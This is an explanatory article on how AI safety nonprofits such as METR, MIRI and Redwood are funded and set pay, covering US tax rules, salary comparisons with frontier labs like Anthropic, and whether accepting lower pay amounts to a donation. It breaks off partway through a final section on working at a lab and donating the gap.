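# Pay at AI safety nonprofits: market salaries, salary sacrifice and donating the difference

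## How AI safety nonprofits are funded and how they set pay

AI safety nonprofits work mainly on research, evaluation, policy or training meant to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Many recruit from the same pool of people as frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models and pay far more. Each nonprofit therefore has to decide how closely to match what its staff could earn elsewhere, and whether to regard any shortfall as a kind of gift from the employee. People in and around the field have argued about this since at least 2012.

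### What these organisations do and who pays for it

METR, in Berkeley, California, measures what AI models can do without human help. Redwood Research works on "AI control", meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the group, began with mathematical research and now mostly argues for an international halt to developing superhuman AI. FAR.AI does research and runs events. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for a few months of research, and Lightcone Infrastructure runs an online forum and a conference venue. These organizations employ machine-learning engineers, policy analysts, writers and event staff, whose other job options vary widely.

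Most AI safety nonprofits sell little or nothing, so they depend on donations from a small number of funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at $409 million. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its own money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is next on the list at $60 million. The digest's 2025 figures add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient accounts for roughly 72%. The total is rough because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and some grants are never publicly listed.

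Counting funds also overstates the number of independent donors. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was the only donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund until Moskovitz joined him in 2026. Tallinn is contributing $34.1 million to that year's main round and Moskovitz $29.0 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a new grant round that Lightcone's head announced in July 2026. A nonprofit that one fund turns down may well be asking the same donor for money when it applies to another.

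Individual budgets show this pattern. Coefficient gave Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Manifund reports that Redwood has a Coefficient grant of more than $70 million over two years. FAR.AI draws on a wider range of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a university research centre and a fund backed by the frontier labs' industry body.

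Donors in effect pay the salaries at AI safety nonprofits. If a nonprofit with 30 staff raises everyone's pay by $20,000, it needs another $600,000 a year, plus payroll taxes, and must either ask a funder for the money or spend less on computing power or future hires. A company would pay for the same raise with its customers' or owners' money. A nonprofit's pay decisions therefore also involve a funder, who often sees the budget and has other uses for the money.

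### The parts of a pay offer

In this hypothetical example, a researcher named Dana has two job offers. A safety nonprofit offers a base salary (fixed yearly cash pay) of $220,000, plus health insurance and pension contributions worth $30,000. A frontier lab offers a base salary of $320,000, benefits worth $40,000, and equity (shares, or rights to shares, in the company). The equity is worth $1 million at the current share price and becomes hers in equal parts over four years, or $250,000 a year.

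Total compensation is the annual value of base salary, bonus, equity and benefits. For Dana, it is $250,000 at the nonprofit and $610,000 at the lab. That is a difference of $360,000, but her base salaries differ by only $100,000, so comparing base pay alone makes the nonprofit look much more competitive than it is. Equity is also the hardest part to value, because the lab's shares may triple or collapse, and if the lab is private, she may have to wait for a chance to sell.

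The lab job is Dana's outside option, the best job she could take instead. Her reservation wage for a job is the lowest pay she would accept to do it. She cares about the nonprofit's work and would do it for a base salary of $180,000, but no less. The nonprofit does not know this number and learns only whether she accepts its offer. Someone with the same lab offer and three children might have a reservation wage of $280,000.

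Suppose Dana tells the nonprofit that she will take $200,000 instead of the $220,000 it was ready to pay. Salary sacrifice here means knowingly accepting less than the employer would otherwise pay, so the employer keeps the difference, in this case $20,000. (In British payroll law, the phrase means swapping pay for benefits.) Dana has also given up the far larger sum that the lab would have paid her, but the nonprofit doesn't save that money because it was never going to pay it. Much of the confusion about how much nonprofit staff "donate" comes from mixing up these two sums.

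### What US law allows

Most American safety nonprofits are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which says that no part of a charity's net earnings may benefit a private shareholder or individual. Dana cannot have equity in the nonprofit because it has no owners. Excessive wages can break the same rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, lists unreasonable compensation among the standard violations, along with cheap loans and personal use of a charity's property.

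The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, tells its examiners in *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 65* (2024) that reasonable compensation is what "like enterprises (whether taxable or tax-exempt)" would ordinarily pay for like services in like circumstances. A charity can therefore compare its pay with that of companies, as well as other charities. The test covers the whole package, including bonuses, severance, deferred pay and insurance.

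Until 1996 the only sanction the tax code specifically authorised was revoking the charity's exemption, a penalty so heavy that the IRS asked Congress for a milder one. Congress responded with a tax on the individuals involved, at rates listed in the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*. If a charity pays its director $500,000 when comparable pay is $400,000, the director has to return the $100,000 excess and owes a tax of 25% of it, or $25,000. A director who fails to return the excess in time owes a further 200% of it, or $200,000. Board members who knowingly and wilfully approved the payment owe 10% of the excess between them, up to $20,000 for any one transaction.

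This tax applies only to people with substantial influence over the organisation and to their relatives. Voting board members, chief executives and finance chiefs count automatically. For others, the IRS weighs facts such as whether the person founded the organisation or runs a large part of it, which could include a research lead at a nonprofit of twenty people. Dana would manage nobody, so the tax probably wouldn't apply to her. Her pay would still have to be reasonable, because the broader ban on private benefit covers everyone and, as the Congressional Research Service explains, allows only incidental benefit.

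The IRS's *Rebuttable presumption* sets out three steps a board can take to protect itself when it sets pay. Members with no conflict of interest approve the pay beforehand, they rely on suitable data about comparable pay, and they record their reasons at the time. If the board takes all three steps, the IRS must presume the pay is reasonable unless it can gather enough evidence to discredit the data. Skipping them isn't a violation, but the board then has to defend the amount on its merits.

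The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) allows a board to use pay for comparable jobs at similar organisations, both taxable and tax-exempt, as well as independent salary surveys and written offers from similar institutions competing for the same person. An organisation with yearly receipts under $1 million needs figures from only three comparable organisations in similar communities. In one example, a national survey showing that university presidents earn 100 to 700 units a year is too coarse because it has no breakdown by size or region. A survey showing a range of 200 to 300 for similar universities in the same area is good enough, and the board may then pay 275.

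By the same reasoning, a safety nonprofit that hires machine-learning engineers could show its board what AI labs pay engineers. It is less clear whether a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is a "similar" institution to a small research charity, and the argument looks weaker for a chief executive than for an engineer who would do much the same work in either place.

Some pay becomes public because charities file a yearly return, Form 990, which anyone can read. The IRS's *Form 990 Part VII* requires a charity to list all its officers, directors and trustees, whatever they earn. It must also list up to 20 key employees with pay above $150,000, and the five highest-paid other employees who earn at least $100,000. The return therefore shows, after a delay, what a safety nonprofit's leaders and highest-paid staff earn, but the pay of most of its researchers stays private unless the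 organisation publishes its salary bands.

The organisation itself also pays a 21% tax on whatever it gives an employee above $1 million in a year. Until recently, this applied only to a charity's five highest-paid employees and anyone who had been among them in a year since 2017. The IRS's *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026) confirms that the tax can apply to any employee for tax years beginning after 31 December 2025. When the IRS (2026) announced the notice in June, it was still working on the detailed regulations, including exceptions for people who work limited hours for the charity. At ordinary salaries, the change will affect few safety nonprofits. But one that tried to match a senior lab researcher's equity in cash, with a package of $3 million a year, would owe $420,000 a year in tax.

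So the law limits nonprofit pay based on what comparable employers pay. It doesn't require charity staff to earn less than people in companies. A nonprofit that pays less does so because it has less money or because it thinks it should.

### From $36,000 a year to the labs' pay scales

AI safety nonprofits had very little money in the field's early years. In March 2012, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was advertising for one or two full-time staff to design exercises for teaching people to reason better, for a new rationality-training organisation. The institute wanted applicants with at least one skill such as professional writing, curriculum design, teaching or illustration. The job paid the institute's standard $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year, with the prospect of much more if the new organisation succeeded.

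One reader objected that people with such skills earned three to four times as much in the San Francisco Bay Area. The low pay bothered him less than the institute's failure to explain it. He thought the institute either wanted people devoted enough to the cause to give up much of their income, in which case it should say so, or hoped to profit from young idealists who did not know how much they could earn elsewhere. He told another reader, a trainee doctor, that he might do more good by earning a doctor's salary and giving the institute whatever he did not need.

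The institute's side replied that it needed help immediately, had no budget at the time, and knew from experience that some skilled people, including its own staff, would work for that money. It denied that the low salary was a "sneaky attempt to obtain only dedicated idealists". People might take the job to learn, because they had few expenses, or as a bet that the new organisation would one day pay market wages. Other readers found the complaint strange. One, writing during a recession with unemployment at 9%, put the offer at 150% of the average American income. The critic replied that full-time workers with a bachelor's degree earned a median of $56,000. The readers disagreed because some were comparing the pay with a software engineer's salary and others with a graduate student's stipend.

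By about 2022, large donors had arrived, pay had risen, and critics now thought salaries were too high rather than too low. The debate took place within effective altruism, the movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, from which many safety nonprofits drew staff and money. Defenders of higher pay argued that altruists respond to money much as other people do, and that better recruitment and motivation would be worth more than the extra wages cost. The head of one small charity found it odd that very altruistic and capable people would need high salaries to stop them leaving for less useful jobs. He also suspected that a generous employer might draw good candidates away from other charities, with no overall gain. The defenders admitted that they had only anecdotes and called for proper data.

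In the same exchange, one participant suggested that people whose work is worth fifty or a hundred times their salary are in effect donating 98 or 99% of it. Another answered that nobody could collect the full value of such work, and that the right fraction is one minus actual salary divided by the highest salary the person could get. For Dana, counting total compensation and taking the lab's offer as her maximum, that is 1 − 250/610, or about 59%. The second formula is a sound measure of what she gives up, but it doesn't measure what the nonprofit receives.

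By 2026 some safety nonprofits were considering the labs' base pay when they set salary bands, though they could not match the labs' equity. Manifund reports that the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds was advertising for engineers at $250,000 to $350,000. That is seven to ten times the 2012 offer before adjusting for inflation, though the work is different.

Two positions have emerged over these fifteen years. The first is that a safety nonprofit should pay roughly what a named group of employers pays for comparable work, and let staff who want less money give some away. Its supporters say that low wages put off good candidates and hide the real cost of the work, and that the savings are small compared with the value of the right hire. The second is that a safety nonprofit should pay well below what the labs offer. Its supporters say that the money belongs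 to donors, who could spend it on other safety work, and that people who believe in that work will often do it for less. They often add that taking a lower salary is the same as taking the full salary and donating the difference.

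## What counts as a market salary

A market salary is what comparable work pays, so it depends on which employers count as comparable. An AI safety nonprofit could look at what other nonprofits pay for the role, what ordinary technology or consulting firms pay, or what a frontier lab would pay the same person.

A nonprofit has offered Dana, the hypothetical researcher, a base salary of $220,000, and the lab has offered her $320,000. The nonprofit salary is 24% above the most common pay in 2023 among staff listed on the tax returns of AI safety and effective altruism organisations, which was about $178,000. It is 3% below the midpoint of the $180,000 to $275,000 range in a mid-2026 advert on ZipRecruiter (2026) for a "member of technical staff" to build AI products in New York. It is 31% below the lab's base salary, and the gap between the two offers grows to 59% when benefits and equity are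 included.

Matching job titles is an unreliable way to find a market salary. AI companies use "member of technical staff" for engineers and researchers of very different seniority. ZipRecruiter puts the average US pay for that title at $14.10 an hour, or about $29,000 for a full-time year, while METR uses it for jobs that start at nearly ten times as much. Most of the jobs in ZipRecruiter's average presumably have nothing to do with AI research.

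### What nonprofits pay

The $178,000 figure comes from MATS's review of its own pay. MATS collected the salaries that many AI safety and effective altruism organisations declared on Form 990 between 2019 and 2023. Pay was generally high, but organisations of similar size, such as Redwood and FAR.AI, paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles, perhaps because some had more money. The forms leave out many people earning under $100,000 and many researchers at larger organisations, so the figures are a better guide to senior pay than to typical pay.

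METR publishes salary ranges in its job adverts, so its pay is easier to follow. In 2024, it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. In December 2025, it advertised a role leading a line of research at $250,000 to $450,000, and it offered the same range for a research post in March 2026. By June, METR (2026) had raised the range to between $285,548 and $503,116, and was open to paying "much higher" for exceptional researchers. Its advert for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* listed the same range, rounded, in August.

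The bottom of the range rose by 59% in about two years and the top by 20%. But these adverts were for different jobs, and the June one merged all of METR's openings for researchers, so they don't show how much any one person's pay rose. METR had also offered more than $503,116 before, with up to $555,000 in 2024 for a manager who would oversee the production of its tests. Its pay outside research was also high that year. METR's *Head of People* offered $275,000 to $315,000.

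METR also seems to have changed the employers it compares its pay with. In a general invitation to apply, first posted in January 2023 and still online in June 2026, METR promises pay "competitive with Bay Area tech roles (excluding equity)". On its newer *Careers* page, it promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs.

Few safety nonprofits pay this much. MIRI reportedly pays its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, $600,000 and its president, Nate Soares, $235,000, which is less than METR's minimum for technical staff. A former MIRI intern recalled being paid at close to the president's rate. One defender of these salaries said that $235,000 is not much, and a critic answered that plenty of specialists and managers at profitable companies outside Silicon Valley earn less. A board that wants to match "other nonprofits" could find a precedent for almost any salary between $180,000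 and $500,000.

### What labs pay

Less is public about base pay at the labs. *What Is a Member of Technical Staff (MTS)?*, a June 2026 guide by the recruitment company Simplify, puts Anthropic's base salaries for technical staff at roughly $300,000 to $425,000, depending on level. OpenAI has reportedly offered $310,000 to $460,000 to researchers on its Preparedness team, which works on catastrophic risks. One outsider guessed that equity would add about $500,000.

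Evidence on total compensation is much better for Anthropic, because the company had to publish its accounts before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month for the third quarter, or about $1.28 million a year. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing, puts equity at $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion quarterly total, with the rest going to wages, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Across 5,300 employees, that is an annual rate of about $830,000 each in equity and $450,000 in everything else.

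This average covers all the company's staff, and a few huge grants can pull it up. It may also understate the cost per person, because it divides the $1.7 billion by the 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of the quarter. Anthropic had only about 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If it was still growing over the summer, fewer than 5,300 people shared the money. Pay still took only 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, 杨 reports, down from more than 200% in 2023.

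| Employer and job | Date | Yearly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and effective altruism organisations, listed staff | 2023 | About $178,000 (most common figure) | Form 990 returns |
| METR, research engineer | 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 base | METR |
| METR, manager for producing evaluations | 2024 | $209,000–$555,000 | METR |
| METR, Head of People | 2024 | $275,000–$315,000 | METR |
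| METR, research lead | December 2025 | $250,000–$450,000 base | METR |
| METR, technical staff | June 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 base | METR |
| METR, infrastructure engineer | June 2026 | $285,548–$428,581 | METR |
| Company in New York, technical staff | Mid-2026 | $180,000–$275,000 | ZipRecruiter |
| Anthropic, technical staff | June 2026 | About $300,000–$425,000 base | Simplify |
| Anthropic, average of all staff, without equity | Third quarter of 2026 | About $450,000, including benefits and payroll taxes | 杨 |
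| Anthropic, average of all staff, with equity | Third quarter of 2026 | About $1.28 million | Kabir |

### The gap in base salary and in total compensation

The midpoint of METR's salary range for technical staff in June 2026 is about $394,000, which is 9% above the $362,500 midpoint of Anthropic's reported range. The comparison is rough, because either employer may hire mostly near one end of its range and the Anthropic figures come from a recruiter's blog. But the figures don't suggest that METR's base pay is lower, so its claim to compete with the labs on base salary looks fair.

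Total compensation at METR is well below Anthropic's. METR matches its employees' pension contributions up to 8% of salary, which is worth about $30,000 to someone earning $394,000. If insurance and other benefits are worth another $30,000, the package is roughly $455,000, compared with an average of $1.28 million at Anthropic. The gap is about $830,000 a year, or 65%, and nearly all of it is equity. At a nonprofit that pays less than METR, such as the one that wants to hire Dana, the base salary is lower too.

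These equity figures depend on the date used to value the shares. In its accounts, a company values a grant of shares at their price on the day of the grant, spreads that cost over the years in which the employee earns them, and doesn't adjust it if the price later rises. The $830,000 is therefore a cost based on past share prices, and an employee may have gained far more or far less.

In 2026 the difference was large. Anthropic's value rose from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion at the IPO (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The next day the shares opened 34% above the IPO price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Suppose Dana had joined in May with a grant of $1 million in shares, to earn over four years. Her grant would have been worth roughly $1.5 million at the IPO price and $2 million when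 trading opened. At the opening price, she would have been earning about $500,000 a year in equity, while the cost in the company's accounts stayed at $250,000 a year.

Press reports of the IPO gave far bigger numbers. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, put employees' average wealth at about $44 million. *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) shows that such a figure is the IPO price times all the shares staff hold through options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and restricted stock units (promises of shares to people who stay long enough), divided by the number of employees. It ignores taxes and the $5.2 billion staff would have to pay to use their options. More than a third of the total was in restricted units, which staff would receive only if they stayed longer.

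The value of employees' holdings also depends on when they joined, which the average doesn't show. The options let staff buy shares at an average of $2.91, under 4% of the IPO price, so many must have been granted when the company was worth far less. Fore reports that at least 400 early employees have holdings worth $100 million or more. Staff other than the founders could sell only 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings.

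How much pay a candidate would give up by joining a nonprofit depends on whether they already work at a lab. Someone choosing between the nonprofit and a new job at a lab would get the lab's shares at today's price and would not benefit from past growth, so those shares count at their value on the day of the grant. Someone who already works at a lab would lose any shares they had not yet earned, and those count at their current price. Shares they already own don't belong in the comparison because they would keep them in either job, although those shares may make a lower salary much easier to live on.

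### Why worthwhile work might pay less

Compensating differentials are a standard explanation in economics for why some jobs pay less than others that need the same skills. People accept less pay for a job they find more pleasant or worthwhile, and demand more for one they find less so. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that public executioners earned more for the amount of work they did than people in any common trade, because the job was so detestable. By the same logic, a job that many people find worthwhile should pay less.

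In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 engineers who could each earn $300,000 at an ordinary firm, 100 would do safety work for $200,000, another 200 would do it for $250,000, and the rest would want the full $300,000. If safety nonprofits need 80 engineers, they can fill every post at $200,000. If they need 250, they have to offer $250,000, and unless they pay people differently for the same job, the 100 keenest engineers get $50,000 more than they would have accepted. The discount from $300,000 depends on the last person the nonprofits need to hire, and it shrinks as they hire more. So safety salaries could have risen since 2012 partly because the field grew, even if nobody in it became less altruistic.

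Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, tried to put a price on this in *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996). He asked final-year Cornell students to choose between pairs of jobs with the same duties and pay but different employers. In one pair, they could write advertisements for the American Cancer Society or for Camel cigarettes. About 88% preferred the Cancer Society. They wanted an average of about $24,000 more a year to switch, and a median of $15,000, at a time when a new graduate might earn $30,000. Frank also found that recent Cornell graduates working at companies earned over 50% more than those at nonprofits, even after he adjusted for sex, field of study and grades.

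The students' choices were hypothetical, and few real choices are as stark as one between working for a cancer charity and working for a cigarette company. Frank's comparison of graduates uses real salaries, but grades and field of study are a crude measure of what an employer would pay for someone. His results are good evidence that many people would accept less for work they approve of, but a safety nonprofit can't use them to work out how much less its next hire would accept.

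Applying this to AI is harder still, because people in the field disagree about which employers are more ethical. Someone who thinks labs are making the world more dangerous may want a large premium to join one, as Frank's students did to work for Camel, while a person who thinks a lab's safety team does as much good as METR has no moral reason to accept less pay at METR. Fore reports that Anthropic, too, increasingly tries to hire people who care more about the work than the money.

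Much of the $830,000 gap exists because investors came to value one company at more than a trillion dollars, so not all of it should be counted as pay given up on principle. Some of METR's staff may have turned down that kind of money for the sake of the work, but others never had the chance to earn it.

### How much less nonprofits pay in general

Labour economists have estimated how much less nonprofits pay than companies by comparing people with similar education, experience and jobs. The gap has tended to shrink as the comparisons have become more careful.

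*The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World* (Anne Preston, 1989) estimates that managers and professionals in US nonprofits earned roughly a fifth less than similar people in companies, based on 1979 data from the Current Population Survey, a large household survey. The gap was much smaller for clerical workers. That would make sense if people accept lower pay for work that does good, since managers have more say than clerks over what the organisation achieves.

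Laura Leete's *Whither the Nonprofit Wage Differential?* (2001) used data from the 1990 census, which covers enough people to compare workers in the same narrow occupation and industry. In that comparison, the gap between nonprofit and company pay disappeared across the economy as a whole, although nonprofits paid less in some industries and more in others. Much of the apparent discount for working at a charity came from the kinds of jobs and industries in which charities are common.

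Even a narrow comparison can miss differences in ability that surveys don't record. Suppose two engineers have the same degree and ten years' experience, and one earns $200,000 at a nonprofit while the other earns $300,000 at a company. The nonprofit engineer sacrifices $100,000 if companies would also have paid them $300,000, but only $10,000 if companies would have paid them $210,000. The comparison can also understate the sacrifice, because a nonprofit may attract people who could have earned more than the typical engineer at a company.

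Estimates of how much pay lawyers sacrifice to do public-interest work can depend heavily on the method used. Burton Weisbrod estimated in 1983 that lawyers in public-interest firms earned about 20% less than they could have made in private practice. In 1988 John Goddeeris analysed lawyers' pay again, this time modelling how they choose between the two kinds of work, and found little evidence of such a sacrifice.

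Another way to address the problem is to follow people who change jobs, since their ability stays much the same. Christopher Ruhm and Carey Borkoski did this in *Compensation in the Nonprofit Sector* (2003), using survey data from 1994 to 1998, and found little sign that moving to or from a nonprofit in itself changed people's pay. This isn't a perfect test either, because people move when they find a good offer, and those who would have taken a big pay cut may have stayed in their jobs.

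None of this research measures the pay gap in AI safety. Most nonprofit workers are in fields such as health care, education and social services, and the surveys largely miss equity, which is how the labs outpay nonprofits. But the research does weaken the idea that charity jobs inherently pay less. A nonprofit hospital has to pay nurses about as much as other local hospitals do. METR likewise has to compete for engineers, but with companies that offer equity as well as salary.

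### Cases that don't fit a benchmark

Suppose Sam does the same work as Dana, equally well, but has no offer from a lab, and Sam's best alternative is a $230,000 job at an ordinary technology firm. If the nonprofit pays both $320,000 to match the lab's base salary, Sam earns far more than any other employer would pay, while Dana still earns far less than her total compensation at the lab would be. Whether $320,000 is "market pay" depends on whether the term means the going rate for the job or what each person could earn elsewhere.

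The lack of an offer is also weak evidence of what someone could earn at a lab. Labs turn some people down, but others never apply because they object to what labs do. If Sam never applied for that reason, a lab might well have offered as much as it offered Dana, but neither Sam nor the nonprofit will find out.

For an operations manager, ordinary firms are the natural comparison, because nearly every employer needs someone to run its hiring, finances and offices. When METR advertised for a head of people in 2024, it said it would also take someone less senior for a narrower job, at about $180,000 to $240,000. That is a plausible salary for similar work at a Bay Area company. But labs also need operations staff, and Anthropic's average of $1.28 million covers recruiters and accountants as well as researchers. Outsiders can't tell how the company divides equity among them, so an operations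 manager who could get a job there may be giving up nearly as much as an engineer, or only a fraction of that.

The benchmarks differ most for policy researchers, who might otherwise work for a government, a university, a think tank or a lab's own policy team. The US government's main pay scale has a maximum of just under $200,000, and most think tanks and universities are nonprofits, so nonprofit pay and ordinary market pay are nearly the same for this work. A lab could offer several times as much once it adds equity, but it needs few policy researchers. A nonprofit that pays each profession its usual rate may pay an engineer twice as much as a policy researcher with similar experience on the same project.

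Some jobs exist only at nonprofits. METR's value as an outside assessor depends on its independence from the companies whose models it tests, so no lab can offer the same job. But most of the job's tasks have equivalents elsewhere. In its August 2026 advert, METR wanted people to run models on tests, fix the software, check the results and explain them to labs and regulators. Labs' own evaluation teams do much of this, so METR can use those teams' salaries as a guide to what the skills are worth.

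A market salary is harder to estimate for MIRI's leaders, because no company would pay anyone to argue for an international halt to its own research. Critics of their salaries have said that the leaders' experience is of little use in any other job. A defender replied that they could do theoretical research elsewhere, and that a nonprofit could reasonably pay $600,000 or more to someone with twenty years in the field. Salary surveys can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about which other jobs these people could do.

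## Accepting lower pay as a donation to the employer

An AI safety nonprofit is ready to pay Maya, an engineer, a base salary of $300,000 (W), but she offers to work for $220,000 (s). According to the equivalence argument, she has in effect donated the difference, W − s, or $80,000, to her employer, because she could have taken the full salary and given back $80,000 with the same result.

| Before tax | Take W and give back W − s | Accept s |
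|---|---|---|
| Salary the nonprofit pays | $300,000 | $220,000 |
| Maya's gift to the nonprofit | $80,000 | $0 |
| What Maya keeps | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Net cost to the nonprofit | $220,000 | $220,000 |

The arithmetic is right, but people use it to support two different claims. Maya can use it to decide how to give. If she was going to donate $80,000 to her employer anyway, she may as well accept $80,000 less in pay. A nonprofit can also use it to defend a pay scale that stops at $220,000, by saying that its staff are donating the rest. The nonprofit's claim is much harder to justify, because it covers people who never made a choice like Maya's.

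Either way, the argument holds only if the employer was willing to pay W and the employee would otherwise have given the difference away. The employer must also be the best recipient and spend the money well, and large donors must not cut their grants in response.

### Whether the employer would have paid W

If the nonprofit had only $240,000 for the post, Maya's sacrifice is $20,000, whatever a company would have paid her. By the same reasoning, the people who worked for MIRI's predecessor for $36,000 a year in 2012 gave it little or nothing in this sense, because it couldn't afford to pay them more.

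Some employers never planned to pay more than they offer, so someone who accepts the offer has not waived any pay. Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, sets its own pay by formula. Its *How we approach charity staff pay and benefits* (2023) explains that a junior associate starts at about the average income in Oxford. Each promotion adds 10%, experience adds up to £10,000, and a few jobs such as software engineering carry a bonus because they are hard to fill. The resulting salaries are usually higher than at most nonprofits and lower than at companies.

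W can also be real at first and then fade. Once Maya has said she will work for $220,000, her employer knows something about her reservation wage and may decide it could fill the job for about that much. The organisation may also get used to the lower payroll. One nonprofit employee who favoured waiving pay admitted that an employer might stop being willing to pay the full salary without anyone noticing, because money it doesn't need to spend feels less real. This problem grows with the amount of pay waived.

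The best way to keep the offer of a full salary real is to put it in writing. Maya's contract can state a salary of $300,000, and she can instruct the nonprofit to pay her $220,000 until she says otherwise. This makes pay reviews awkward, though. Someone who takes $75,000 of a $100,000 salary and thinks the job is now worth $120,000 has to argue for a $20,000 raise, when she could get $25,000 more just by asking for the rest of her current salary.

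### Whether the employee would have given the money away

Some people who already give away much of their income would accept lower pay as another way to donate. One former Google employee had moved to a nonprofit and was part of a couple that gave away half its income. The couple thought they were drawing on their savings to do this, but found that they were $9,000 richer than two years before. The nonprofit employee then asked for a pay cut of $15,000 a year, or 10%.

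A low pay scale applies to everyone, though, including people who would have kept the money. Suppose ten engineers would each work for $220,000, and the nonprofit considers paying them all $300,000. If three would give back the extra $80,000 and seven would keep it, the higher scale would cost $800,000 more a year and bring in $240,000 in gifts, leaving the nonprofit $560,000 worse off. So when some staff wouldn't donate the difference, low pay is better for the nonprofit's budget than high pay with voluntary gifts, provided the same people still take the jobs.

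One critic of market salaries made this point by comparing pay with organ donation, where far more people take part if the law assumes their consent. People who start with a lower salary likewise don't have to consciously decide to part with money. His opponent answered that this amounts to tricking staff into giving more than they would knowingly choose to. The complaint is fair if applicants don't know that the nonprofit could pay more. Applicants who know this and still accept $220,000 haven't been tricked, but the seven who would have kept the money haven't made a donation either, because they have only accepted a job at the advertised salary.

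Even for a generous employee, the size of the pay cut can overstate the increase in giving. If Maya used to give $30,000 a year to malaria charities and stops because she feels that her $80,000 pay cut is her contribution, her total giving has risen by only $50,000.

### Whether the employer is the best place for the money

Someone may do the most good by working at one charity and donating to another. In *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week*, an online question session with the charity's staff, Adams gives the example of GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households. Many of its employees may be right to think they can do the most good by working there, and still believe that another dollar would do more at Malaria Consortium.

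The same can happen in AI safety. An engineer's skills may be most useful at a research nonprofit that has plenty of money, while her donations would do more for a lobbying group that big foundations can't easily support. One participant in the debate about waiving pay preferred to take the higher salary and give to political candidates, because American law limits how much any one person can give a campaign, so a rich donor can't fill the gap. Others want to spread their contributions across causes. Someone who works on detecting pandemics and also gives up part of their salary to the same project has put both time and money into one cause.

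Staff may also overrate the organisation they work for, and some effective altruists have suggested a norm against donating to one's employer. But an insider can often see whether a project is going well long before its funders can. This is a good reply for a research lead who sees the budget and the results, but a weaker one for a new programmer who works for very little because the project sounds worthwhile. A funder asked to pay the programmer a full salary would have examined the project first, and accepting low pay may help the project avoid that check.

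Even a good organisation may not have much use for the money. The $80,000 Maya gives up could pay for computing power or part of another hire, but if two overworked managers limit the nonprofit's growth, it may sit in the bank. She might also work less hard because she knows she is paid less, forgetting that she still takes up a post and a manager's time. A cash gift to the nonprofit would go into the same bank account, so doubts about its spending are a reason to give elsewhere, whether she would have given through lower pay or in cash.

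### When a large donor gives less in response

A large donor may reduce its grant to a nonprofit when the nonprofit's costs fall or other people's gifts to it rise. This is called funder offset. If the donor cuts its grant by a share f of Maya's sacrifice, the nonprofit gains only (1 − f) × (W − s), and the donor keeps f × (W − s) for other uses.

| How the donor sets its grant | f | Nonprofit gains | Donor keeps |
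|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum, whatever happens to costs | 0 | $80,000 | $0 |
| 60% of the nonprofit's costs | 0.6 | $32,000 | $48,000 |
| Whatever the nonprofit still needs after other income | 1 | $0 | $80,000 |

The share of waived pay that the employer keeps can change over time. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 update from its head of AI and biosecurity grants, describes a three-year, $68 million grant renewal for Epoch AI. If an Epoch employee waived pay during those years, Epoch would probably keep the savings at first. When the grant came up for renewal, Coefficient would see a smaller payroll and could offer less.

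The donor might give its share to other AI safety groups. If the money returns to a general budget, some might go to global health or farm animal welfare, and if the donor can't find enough good projects, it might stay invested for years. Suppose f is 0.75, so that $60,000 of Maya's $80,000 goes back to the donor and the nonprofit keeps $20,000. If the nonprofit does one unit of good per dollar and the donor's other grants do 0.8, her $80,000 does 20,000 + 0.8 × 60,000 = 68,000 units of good. That is less than the 80,000 it would have done if her employer had kept it all, but it may still be more than she could achieve by picking a charity herself.

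Funder offset matters less to employees who trust the funder. The employee who made the case for waiving pay generally liked how the big effective altruist funders spent their money, and was content for them to have more of it. Another person stopped waiving pay at a well-funded organisation because of funder offset, and began giving start-up money to individuals whom the big funders might miss. This came to seem less useful as funders began paying other people to look for such individuals.

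The same thing can happen if Maya takes her full salary and gives $80,000 back. A donor who covers whatever the nonprofit still needs will cut its grant by $80,000 either way, so the employer may gain far less than $80,000 from either choice. Offset therefore makes waiving pay worse than donating to the employer only if the donor watches the payroll closely and ignores small gifts.

### Working at a lab and donating the gap

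A broader version of the equivalence argument compares two employers. Dana might say that joining the nonprofit for $250,000 in total compensation is like working at the lab for $610,000 and donating the $360,000 difference. Before tax, she has $250,000 left in both cases.

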